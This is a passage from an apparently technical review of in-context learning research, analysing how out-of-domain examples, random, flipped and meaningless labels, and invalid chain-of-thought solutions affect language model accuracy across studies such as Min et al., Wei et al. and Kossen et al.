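The four instruction-tuned models gain less from normal examples, 0.9 points on average, and three of them score lower with out-of-domain examples than with none. The share of the normal gain that remains with out-of-domain examples means little when that gain is so small. For Mistral-7B-Instruct the share is about minus 370%, because the model gains only 0.5 points with normal examples and loses 1.8 with out-of-domain ones. Llama-2-70b-chat is a clearer case, because it gains 2.1 points with normal examples and none with out-of-domain ones. These models have already learned to answer questions without examples, and unrelated examples seem mostly to interfere with this.

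### What changes along with the subject

Replacing history questions with chemistry questions changes several things at once, so we can't tell from the scores whether the remaining 2.2 points come from subject knowledge in the examples.

The examples may help by indicating which subject the model is being tested on. Alzahrani and colleagues tested a similar idea by deleting the subject's name from the opening line of the normal prompt. No model's score moved by more than 0.6 points in the zero-shot test or 0.5 in the five-shot test. The name evidently adds little to what the questions reveal, so it is less likely that the examples help by identifying the subject, though they may convey it more fully than a name does.

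The examples rarely contain the answer, so their vocabulary is perhaps a more plausible explanation. A series of questions about contracts and torts may make the legal senses of words more probable and help the model recall what it already knows. This would be closer to task recognition than to task learning.

Some subjects also have their own layout. MMLU's moral scenarios questions describe two situations and ask in which the narrator does something clearly wrong, with options such as "Wrong, Not wrong". An example from another subject doesn't show how to read these options. Moral scenarios makes up 895 of the 14,042 questions. If seeing the layout raised a model's accuracy on this subject by 20 points, its overall score would rise by 1.3 points, more than 40% of the average five-shot gain. Alzahrani and colleagues give one average per model for these runs, so we can't tell whether the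 gain is spread evenly or concentrated in a few subjects.

The difficulty of the examples may also affect scores. All seven base models scored higher with out-of-domain examples than with trivial ones, by 0.9 points on average. A base model may be more likely to continue with correct answers after hard questions answered correctly than after children's questions. But the trivial examples also differ from real MMLU questions in length, style and who wrote them, so the 0.9-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

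Changing the examples also changes their correct answer letters. Alzahrani and colleagues tested an extreme case on three subjects, giving all five examples the same correct letter, and reported drops of about 11 to 28 points. Those drops are mostly an artefact of comparing scores on three hard subjects with the models' averages over all 57. Compared with normal five-shot scores on the same three subjects, most of the changes are within 5 points in either direction, and the test has only 300 questions. The largest change is an 11-point loss for Llama-2-7b when every example answer is A. An ordinary mixture of letters should matter much less.

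The last candidate is prompt length. Extra text might change a model's behavior regardless of its content, and one experiment showed a large effect of this kind. In *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how well BERT, a small language model from 2018, marks the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They appended demonstrations to each sentence, then replaced every word of the demonstrations with random tokens. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds.

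| Text added to the sentence | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7 |
| Normal demonstrations | 46.3 |
| Random tokens from the whole vocabulary | 41.3 |
| Random tokens from the training sentences | 46.0 |

By the formula above, random tokens from the whole vocabulary kept 72% of the gain, and random tokens from the training sentences kept nearly all of it. Using half as many tokens from the training sentences lowered their score to 98% of its full value.

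But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on about eight sentences, with the same added text during training and testing, so its weights could adapt to that text. Scores varied widely between runs. The benefit shrank to 6 points with ten training examples per type of name and almost vanished with 20. With RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, even normal demonstrations added only 2 points. The experiment is a good reason to include meaningless text as a control, but it is weak evidence about a model whose weights stay fixed.

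For MMLU, the trivial examples serve as a rough control for length, because they make the prompt longer but most models score no higher with them. Extra text alone is therefore unlikely to produce the five-shot gain, although a proper test would use irrelevant text as long as the normal examples.

### Unrelated text in other tasks

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, made a more drastic change and found larger losses in performance. They used five classification datasets, with tasks such as detecting hate speech or paraphrases, and four multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They replaced the text in every demonstration with a random sentence from an unrelated collection and attached a random label from the task's set, so a news sentence might carry the label "hate".

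The researchers ran this experiment on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and on MetaICL, a 774-million-parameter model that its developers had further trained on few-shot prompts. They scored each model with a direct method, which measures how probable each label is after the text, and a channel method, which measures how probable the text is after each label. In three of the four combinations of model and method, the unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points compared with normal text that also had random labels. The random labels had a small effect of their own, which the next section covers. On the multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse with the unrelated sentences than with no demonstrations.

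The losses on MMLU were at most 2.8 points. The contrast seems to depend more on how much of the task is clear from the test question alone, and how much of it the altered demonstrations still convey. The type of task seems to matter less, because Min and colleagues found losses on multiple-choice questions as well as in classification.

A classification prompt can be much less clear than an MMLU question with its options listed, which is nearly self-explanatory. The sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" doesn't by itself indicate whether the task is to judge the sentiment, name the topic or decide whether a machine wrote it. The demonstrations have to convey the task. Film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" do this even if some labels are wrong, while news sentences with the same labels do it badly.

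The replacements also differed in whether they illustrated a task. An out-of-domain MMLU example is still a real exam question with a correct answer, so a model can infer from it that the task is to answer exam questions correctly, whereas a random sentence with a random label illustrates no task. This difference could explain the losses on the multiple-choice datasets, where the model also had to compare the text of the answers instead of picking a letter. Min and colleagues suggest that in-domain text makes the task more like ordinary language modeling, because in training a model predicts text that follows similar text.

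Finally, the normal examples add only about 3 points on MMLU, so replacing them can't lower the score by much more than that unless the replacements make the model worse than it is with no examples. The drop could be larger on tasks where demonstrations add 10 or 20 points.

MetaICL with direct scoring kept 95% of the gain from normal demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice, even though the sentences were irrelevant and the labels random. Min and colleagues attribute this to its extra training, which they think taught it to use the simplest features of a prompt, such as its layout and the set of possible labels. Scores were much lower when they listed only the labels, so pairing the labels with text helped even when the text was irrelevant.

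The share of the gain that a model keeps depends on what its zero-shot prompt lacks as well as on how the model uses examples, so MetaICL's 95% and Mistral-7B's 0% do not show that MetaICL relies on the format and Mistral-7B on the content. MetaICL's zero-shot prompt left out the format and the set of labels, so demonstrations that restored both brought back most of the gain. Mistral-7B's zero-shot prompt already had both. Comparisons of this share are safest between models given the same prompts.

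### Classifiers as a measure of the examples

In all of these experiments, the score that the examples could support without stored knowledge is unknown. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) estimates it by giving the same examples to two simple classifiers. One, k-nearest neighbors (kNN), here gives a text the most common label among the k examples in the prompt. The other, logistic regression, learns a weight for each word. Both classifiers use only the examples, so their accuracy is a rough estimate of P, the score from the prompt alone in the first section's formula.

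They compared these classifiers with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six datasets. For each test item, a program chose the training examples most similar to it. Even the closest examples are sometimes irrelevant, so a human annotator judged each example's relevance for 50 test items per dataset.

The table gives results for kNN and GPT-4o-mini with ten examples. The agreement scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers match no more often than chance and 1 when they are identical. The last column compares GPT-4o-mini's answers without examples to its answers with ten deliberately poor examples.

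| Dataset | kNN accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Share of examples relevant | Agreement with kNN | Agreement, no examples and poor examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 88% | 89% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| News Category (topic) | 82% | 87% | 66% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 78% | 78% | 76% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 72% | 92% | 60% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
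| AuTexTification (human or machine author) | 59% | 58% | 31% | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| SemEval-2019 (tweets) | 46% | 70% | 21% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

GPT-4o-mini and kNN usually give the same answers when most examples are relevant, as in AG News. On SST-2 and SemEval-2019, GPT-4o-mini scores at least 20 points higher than kNN. Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that a language model behaves like a classifier when its examples are relevant and falls back on stored knowledge when they are not. This helps only if the model has useful knowledge. On AuTexTification, GPT-4o-mini gives almost the same answers with poor examples as with none, but even with similar examples it is barely better than chance.

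The evidence for the general rule is thin. Across the six datasets, relevance correlates with kNN agreement at 0.73 for ten examples and 0.80 for 20. With only six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of labels and how familiar the task is. Nor does agreement in AG News prove that the language model used the examples, since two good classifiers will agree on most items however they reach their answers.

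Comparing answers given with no examples and with poor examples tests the fallback more directly, because a model that ignores poor examples should give its zero-shot answers. Only seven of the 18 agreement values reach 0.61, the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement (four of six for GPT-4o-mini, two for Qwen and one for Llama), although Narnoli and Surdeanu describe the vast majority as substantial to near-perfect. Each value is based on just 50 items.

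SemEval-2019 is the hardest dataset to explain by a fallback to stored knowledge, although it should show the fallback most clearly, since it has the least relevant examples and one of GPT-4o-mini's largest advantages over kNN. Poor examples changed so many answers that agreement with the zero-shot run was only 0.13. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on this dataset also rose from 58% with one example to 74% with 30. The model apparently learned something from examples that the annotator had mostly judged irrelevant, perhaps how the dataset uses its four labels, "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "irrelevant".

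Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that they have not shown that relevance is the cause. They propose changing only the quality of the examples while keeping the model, the dataset and the number of examples fixed. The out-of-domain test on MMLU comes close to this. In that test, base models lost most of the benefit of the examples and almost none of their stored knowledge.

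## Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Other experiments keep the questions in the examples and change only their labels. The table shows four ways to label the same invented film reviews before a model judges a fifth review.

| Review in the prompt | Gold | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| I walked out after an hour. | negative | negative | positive | bar |
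| Clumsy and far too long. | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| The whole cast is wonderful. | positive | positive | negative | foo |

Examples with random labels still show the model what the texts look like, what the possible answers are and how to format them, but no rule connects the reviews to their labels. Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts the usual meaning of the label words. Meaningless labels also follow a consistent rule, but the model can learn what a label like "foo" stands for only from the examples.

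### Scores that survive random labels

Min and colleagues ran the best-known test of random labels in the same study as their test of unrelated sentences. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets (16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice). To save money, they ran the two largest models on only six datasets. They again used 16 examples per prompt and both the direct and the channel method.

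Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL, the model with extra training on few-shot prompts, dropped by less than one point.

On nine of the datasets, the researchers also raised the share of wrong labels in steps to 100%. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the gain from examples in classification and 100% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

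Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time", if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. The models may ignore the link in the prompt and use one they stored in training. In a broader sense they do learn, because the examples show them the label set, the kind of text and the format. The conclusion also implies that few-shot prompts may fail on any task whose link the model has not already stored.

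The multiple-choice results are weak evidence for this conclusion. In a sentiment task, every example illustrates the same relationship between text and label, so wrong labels can teach a wrong rule. In multiple choice, each question has its own answer. An example stating that plants absorb oxygen to make sugar is false, but it doesn't point to any particular wrong answer about the boiling point of water. A model could learn from every example without becoming less accurate. For the same reason, wrong answers to other questions should lower accuracy on a test like MMLU much less than a planted wrong answer to the test question itself.

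The classification results are better evidence. Three of the five classification datasets in this part of the study have two labels, so making every label wrong in those datasets is the same as flipping them. The pairing of inputs with labels evidently had very little effect on MetaICL's answers and somewhat more on GPT-J's.

### Tasks where wrong labels do damage

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many datasets hide large differences between them. They tested GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the results:

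accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × s

They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0 means that the correctness of the labels doesn't affect accuracy, and a sensitivity of 1 means that accuracy falls by one percentage point for each percentage point drop in correct labels. In their own setup, the overall sensitivity was as high as 0.309. At that rate, getting half the labels in a prompt wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points, three times the largest average loss that Min and colleagues reported. Sensitivity on single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value on a hate speech dataset from a white supremacist forum.

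Their other measure compares the loss from random labels with the whole gain from examples:

ground-truth label effect ratio = (gold score − random-label score) / (gold score − zero-shot score)

This is one minus the share of the gain that a model keeps, which the previous section used for out-of-domain examples.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring method. Yoo and colleagues mostly used direct scoring, and sensitivity fell when they switched to channel scoring. On the datasets where they found sensitivity below 0.1, the model hardly beat guessing even with correct labels. Min and colleagues note that, with direct scoring, several of their models were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so some of the small losses Min and colleagues found may mean little.

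However, the figure of 0.815 may exaggerate how much the model learned from the pairs. Only about one sentence in nine in that dataset contains hate speech, so in a random draw of 16 examples, about 14 will be labeled "not hate". Flipping the labels turns most of them into "hate". A model that ignored the sentences and repeated the most common label in its prompt would score about 89% with gold labels and 11% with flipped ones, which is a sensitivity of 0.78. Min and colleagues scored classification with macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight. On that measure, flipping the labels would lower the same model's score by about 37 points instead of 78.

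When every example in a prompt has the same label, models can fail to give a different one. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested whether six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters could tell if short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fit a dog or a cat. With eight examples and balanced labels, the models got 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight labels were "cat", they got 12% or less right. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

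Random labels also did more damage here than in the earlier study. In this task, which had four animals to choose from, they lowered accuracy from 78–92% to 45–73%. One possible reason is that a random draw changes how often each label appears as well as which text it goes with. When a program draws eight labels from a set of four, any given label is missing from one prompt in ten. When Liu left "dog" out of the labels, the three models recognised between 1% and 46% of the dogs. Shuffling the correct labels among the examples avoids this problem because it breaks up the pairs but keeps the count of each label.

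### Changes that accuracy does not show

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) recorded probabilities as well as accuracy, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the model's context window.

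Their main measure was the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When a model could do the task with gold labels, random labels almost always lowered the log-likelihood significantly. LLaMA-2-70B did worse on all nine tasks. On the film reviews of SST-2, its log-likelihood fell by 0.51, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct label by about 1.7. A probability of 90% would fall to 54%, so the model would still give the right answer and its accuracy would not change.

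Accuracy also fell in many of the LLaMA runs, sometimes to the level of guessing. This effect grows with prompt length and model size, which Kossen and colleagues suggest is why the earlier study saw so little of it. That study mostly stopped at 16 examples, and only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters.

To test whether models can learn a link they have not stored, the researchers took private messages between two of the paper's authors, which could not have been in any training data, and asked the models who had written each one. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with size and with more examples. This contradicts the strict reading of the earlier conclusion, since a model could only have learned how these two people write from the prompt. The link may still have been simple. If one of them always opened with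 the same greeting, for instance, matching a few words would be enough.

### Why an unchanged score proves little

A model may be using the label on every example even if random labels leave its accuracy and confidence almost unchanged. Suppose the model keeps a tally that starts at ten points because of what it learned in training. Each correctly labeled example adds a point, and each wrongly labeled one subtracts a point. The model uses the labels in their usual sense if the total is above zero and reverses them if it is below zero.

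| Labels on 16 examples | Points from the examples | Total | How the model uses the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | +16 | +26 | Usual sense |
| Random | 0 on average | +10 | Usual sense |
| Flipped | −16 | −6 | Reversed |

With random labels, the total drops to zero or below only when three or fewer of the 16 labels happen to be correct, which occurs in about 1% of prompts. The model would therefore be almost as accurate with random labels as with gold ones, even though it counts every label and reverses all its answers when the labels are flipped.

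Random labels contradict one another, so a model that learns sensibly from its prompt should infer no new rule from them and answer from stored knowledge. Bayesian models of few-shot prompting, which a later section covers, make this idea precise. An experimenter who wants to show that a model ignores the input-label pairs therefore needs labels that are consistently wrong, such as flipped labels.

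The tally also complicates the use of random labels to isolate task recognition. Pan and colleagues used random labels for this purpose on 16 classification datasets, with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Scores with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. With eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing. Scores with gold labels rose further above those with random labels as the models grew and the prompts got longer. The researchers concluded that even small models can recognise a task and that large ones are not much better at it.

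But a flat line could also result from two opposite trends cancelling out. Larger models usually have more stored knowledge of the task, which should raise their scores. The labels also influence them more, which should lower their scores because the labels here are random. The random-label score would then underestimate how well the largest models recognise the task.

### Gains that do not depend on correct labels

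In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain the small effect of wrong labels by splitting the gain from examples into three parts. They let four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT, answer freely, and compared each answer given without examples to the one given with five. Some answers without examples fell outside the label set, such as "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. Others had the right meaning but in a form the scoring program didn't recognise, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment".

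The researchers attribute a gain to the label set when examples turn an answer outside that set into a correct one, and to the format when examples turn an answer in an unrecognised form into a correct one. They subtract from each count any correct answers that the examples changed in the opposite direction. They call the rest of the gain discrimination, and it comes from questions where the answers with and without examples were both valid labels.

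Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Adding examples brings 12 answers into the label set and fixes the form of 6 more, and all 18 are then correct. Among the answers that were already valid, 9 change from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The total gain is 19 points, but only one of them comes from discrimination.

Long and colleagues found a similar result on nine classification datasets. Most of the gain from examples came from showing the label set and format. The gain from discrimination, or choosing the right label from the set, was small and unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Wrong labels lowered discrimination and the total gain but left the gains from label set and format intact. A detailed instruction that listed the permitted labels improved performance about as much as the examples did.

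This convincingly explains why wrong labels do little harm when a model writes its own answers, but it can only partly explain the results of Min and colleagues. Their program compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so no answer could be invalid.

### Flipped labels and how often models follow them

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped an increasing share of the example labels in six two-way classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had 32 examples, 16 per class, and each task had 100 test questions. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that relied on the usual meaning of the words would keep its normal score, while one that followed the examples would fall below 50%.

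The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31%. Smaller models changed much less and often stayed above 50%. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, so the researchers grouped it with the small models. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall below the level of guessing at any size.

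For a two-way task, a short calculation turns such scores into the share of answers that follow the flip. Let a be the accuracy with gold labels and f the share of questions on which the flipped examples reverse the model's answer. If the model would have been right, the reversal makes it wrong. If it would have been wrong, the reversal makes it right, because there are only two labels. So:

score = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

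Solving for f gives:

f = (a − score) / (2a − 1)

For text-davinci-002, f is (90.3 − 22.5) / (180.6 − 100), or about 84%. If it always followed the flip, it would still score 9.7%, because reversing its wrong answers would make them right. For PaLM, f is at least 69% whatever its normal accuracy a, because f rises as a falls.

Flipped labels may sometimes just confuse the model into guessing, and the formula counts each guess as half a reversal. Even if text-davinci-002 guessed on every question where it didn't follow the flip, it would have to follow the flip on at least 68% of questions to score as low as 22.5%. The formula also assumes that the model reverses its right and wrong answers equally often. Without that assumption, it could have reversed between 75% and 86% of its right answers. The scores are averages over six tasks, so the results for single tasks may differ a good deal.

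A score of exactly 50% gives an f of 50% for any a. GPT-3 may have followed the flip half the time, or it may have been guessing. Either way, it did not ignore the flipped labels, because its score fell from well above 50%. Wei and colleagues distinguish between losing the usual meaning of the labels and overriding it, but their summary, in which small models "ignore flipped labels", is too strong for GPT-3.

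The finding that instruction tuning makes a model less likely to follow flipped labels is also narrower than it first appears. Text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, followed them more closely than any PaLM model. Flan-PaLM was trained with ordinary words as labels, which may have made it rely more on their usual meanings.

Kossen and colleagues kept adding examples until the prompt was full. The large models they plotted learned the flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but remained less certain than with normal labels. This gap levelled off instead of shrinking, so the researchers concluded that more examples would not remove the influence of stored knowledge. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped in short prompts but not in long ones.

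When a prompt mixes correct and wrong labels, the model's score depends on the order of the examples as well as on how many labels are wrong. In another of their tests, the model saw equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, with all of one kind before the other, and its answers leaned towards whichever kind came last. Liu found an extreme case with eight examples, in which one corrective example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

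### What meaningless labels add

If a model doesn't follow flipped labels, it may have failed to learn the reversed mapping, or it may have learned it but given more weight to what a label such as "positive" normally means. Meaningless labels have no usual meaning that conflicts with the examples, so they can help distinguish failing to learn a mapping from preferring stored knowledge.

Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar" throughout. The largest models lost very little accuracy compared with normal labels, and small ones lost more. Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B on this test, although the Flan-PaLM models were worse at following flipped labels. Instruction tuning had therefore made the models less likely to label a bad review "positive" when the examples did so, but it had not damaged their ability to learn a link between reviews and labels from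 examples.

Pan and colleagues used digits, letters or symbols as labels to isolate task learning. They reassigned the labels for every prompt because they had found that models associate even the digit 0 with "negative". Scores rose steeply with model size and, in large models, with the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with normal labels. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned the labels A and B equally well whichever class each one stood for. The models needed more examples to learn these labels than normal ones, but fewer than for flipped ones.

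A high score with meaningless labels shows that the model used the example pairs, since nothing in its training connects "foo" with good reviews. But the model may not have learned to recognise good reviews from those examples. If it can already tell praise from complaint, it only has to work out which label stands for which. It may still rely mostly on stored knowledge, in which case tasks it knows less well should be harder. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues found that performance improved much less with model size on judging whether one sentence follows from another than on judging sentiment.

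A link between inputs and labels is entirely new only if the inputs are unfamiliar too. Wei and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex models lists of 16 random whole numbers, labeled according to whether a hidden weighted sum was above or below a threshold. The largest model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. Together with the private messages, this result is the clearest evidence that some models learn a new link from the prompt, but it also suggests that they learn such links far less well than familiar links whose labels have been renamed.

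Min and colleagues also tried random English words as labels, but they paired them with the texts at random, so the prompt contained no link between texts and labels. With direct scoring, the models did 5 to 16 points worse than with labels picked at random from the task's actual labels. This test measures what the models gain from seeing the possible answers, not whether they can learn a new link.

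### Small models since 2025

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both because they always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

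The same paper's accuracies show something quite different. The table covers two of the five two-way tasks, SST-2 and the hate speech dataset ETHOS, with eight examples per prompt. The values of f come from the formula above.

| Model | SST-2, normal | SST-2, flipped | f | ETHOS, normal | ETHOS, flipped | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 37.4 | 65% | 75.2 | 34.6 | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 47.4 | 53% | 66.8 | 53.7 | 39% |
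| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7 | 55.8 | 43% | 68.4 | 59.4 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 60.9 | 37% | 72.4 | 56.2 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 48% | 78.1 | 36.4 | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2 | 66.9 | 25% | 73.0 | 35.9 | 81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7 | 81.6 | 11% | 69.1 | 57.3 | 31% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1 | 63.0 | 35% | 75.1 | 43.1 | 64% |

Across the five two-way tasks, 13 of the 40 scores with flipped labels are below 50%, although one of those models also scored below 50% with correct labels. The Llama-3.1-8B base model followed the flip on about two-thirds of the film reviews and four-fifths of the ETHOS texts. Its instruction-tuned version followed it less often on four of the five tasks, which agrees with the result for Flan-PaLM.

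These figures probably underestimate how well the models can follow flipped labels. Krishna Kumar stopped at eight examples, a quarter as many as Wei and colleagues used, and the scores were still falling. On SST-2, the Llama-3.1-8B base model scored 83.4% with two flipped examples, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. Every prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, which reinforces the labels' usual meaning.

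The high value for Gemma-3-1B on ETHOS needs a different explanation from the others, because the model scored only 30% on the task without examples and so had little useful knowledge to override. Following flipped labels is stronger evidence of learning on tasks like SST-2, which most of these models could do well without examples.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, the usual design, which can look back at every earlier token. Two were state-space models, which compress the earlier text into a running summary, and two were hybrids. On 16 classification and multiple-choice datasets, all seven did worse as the share of correct labels fell. When a quarter of the labels or fewer were correct, adding more examples lowered the scores further.

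The researchers also flipped the labels in both the examples and the scoring, so that an answer counted as correct if it followed the flip. Every model scored higher than it did with no examples, and they concluded that all the designs can learn a reversed link between inputs and labels. The improvement doesn't prove this. A model that gets 70% of a two-way task right without examples would score 30% once the scoring is reversed. If the flipped examples only made it guess at random, its score would rise to about 50% even though it had learned nothing. The score has to exceed 50% to show that the model follows the flip.

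Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested four Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts with 12 examples. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label. A margin of 0 means the model gives both labels the same probability, and a margin of 1 means it gives the supported label about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

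Each prompt appeared once with normal word labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with those labels swapped. The examples and the meaning of the words support the same answer when the labels are normal, and opposite answers when they are swapped. Half the sum of the two margins therefore measures the effect of the examples, and half the difference measures the effect of word meaning.

| Qwen3 base model | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, normal labels | Margin, flipped labels | Pull of the examples | Pull of word meaning |
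|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the influence of the examples and the influence of word meaning roughly cancel out. Both grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster, so larger models follow flipped labels more. The 8-billion-parameter model favors the flipped label by a factor of nearly three.

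Gao and Gao also tested the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model. Both pulls were more than 2.5 times as strong as in the base model, but the balance between them hardly changed. So instruction tuning doesn't always make a model favor word meaning, though it seems to have done so in Flan-PaLM. The effect probably depends on how developers tune the model.

### How far the claim about size holds

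Wei and colleagues described following flipped labels as an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only once models are large enough. That claim no longer holds for small models in general. With eight flipped examples, the Llama-3.1-8B base model's accuracy fell well below 50% on both SST-2 and ETHOS. GPT-3, which is more than 20 times larger, fell only to the level of guessing with 32 examples, averaged over six tasks that included these two. Kossen and colleagues had already disputed the claim in 2023 because flipped labels also changed the predictions of the smaller models they tested.

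A model's training probably matters as much as its size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 50 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Parameter count is therefore a poor way to compare models from different years or developers.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that among models one developer trained in a similar way, larger ones tend to follow flipped labels more, as in PaLM and Qwen3. But in the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model follows the flip less than the 1-billion-parameter one on both tasks in the table above, and on ETHOS even the 12-billion-parameter model follows it less than the smallest.

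The change with size also looks gradual. In Qwen3, the margin with flipped labels rises from −0.03 in the smallest model to 0.14, 0.35 and then 1.05 in the largest. A test that records only whether a model prefers the flipped label would show this as a sudden switch. Much of the apparent emergence in the 2023 results may come from treating 50% accuracy as a dividing line in this way.

The recent experiments with flipped labels stop at 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how far the trend continues in frontier models. The closest evidence is Jeripity Venkata's test of false statements, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the false answer unless the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge. This suggests a frontier model would readily follow flipped labels, and that an instruction could change its behavior. But repeating a stated answer is easier than working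 out a reversed rule from examples, and a model trained to be helpful might treat the labels as mistakes and correct them.

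## Worked solutions as examples, and models trained to reason

For problems that take several steps, examples usually include the whole solution as well as the answer:

```
Question: A shop has 5 boxes of 12 pens and sells 18 pens. How many pens are left?
Solution: 5 boxes of 12 pens make 60 pens. 60 − 18 = 42. The answer is 42.
```

Question: A library has 8 shelves of 30 books and lends out 45. How many books are left?
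Solution:
```

Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. The model writes out its own solution before it answers. A worked example can supply a method (here, multiply and then subtract), a style (such as ending with "The answer is"), and a rough length for the solution. A change in the score could come from any of these. But the experimenter can read the model's solution and see which features of the examples it shares.

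### Examples with invalid reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Boshi Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether the reasoning in the examples has to be valid. They rewrote every solution by hand so that its steps no longer justified the answer, but kept the correct final answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the question, to get 39.

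The experiments tested text-davinci-002 on 800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on the 125 questions of Bamboogle, which require linking several facts. One further condition shuffled the order of the valid steps, and another replaced them with steps about a different problem.

| Solutions in the examples | GSM8K (accuracy) | Bamboogle (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4 | 20.6 |
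| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Valid steps in shuffled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Steps about a different problem | 11.0 | 23.9 |

According to the paper's summary, worked solutions with invalid reasoning achieve 80% to 90% of normal performance. They produce 73% of the gain from valid ones on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle.

Boshi Wang and colleagues' counts suggest a systematic difference between the valid and invalid prompts, although they think one is unlikely. On 196 of the GSM8K problems, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer, and on 134 of those it was the valid prompt. A split this uneven would almost never occur if validity made no difference.

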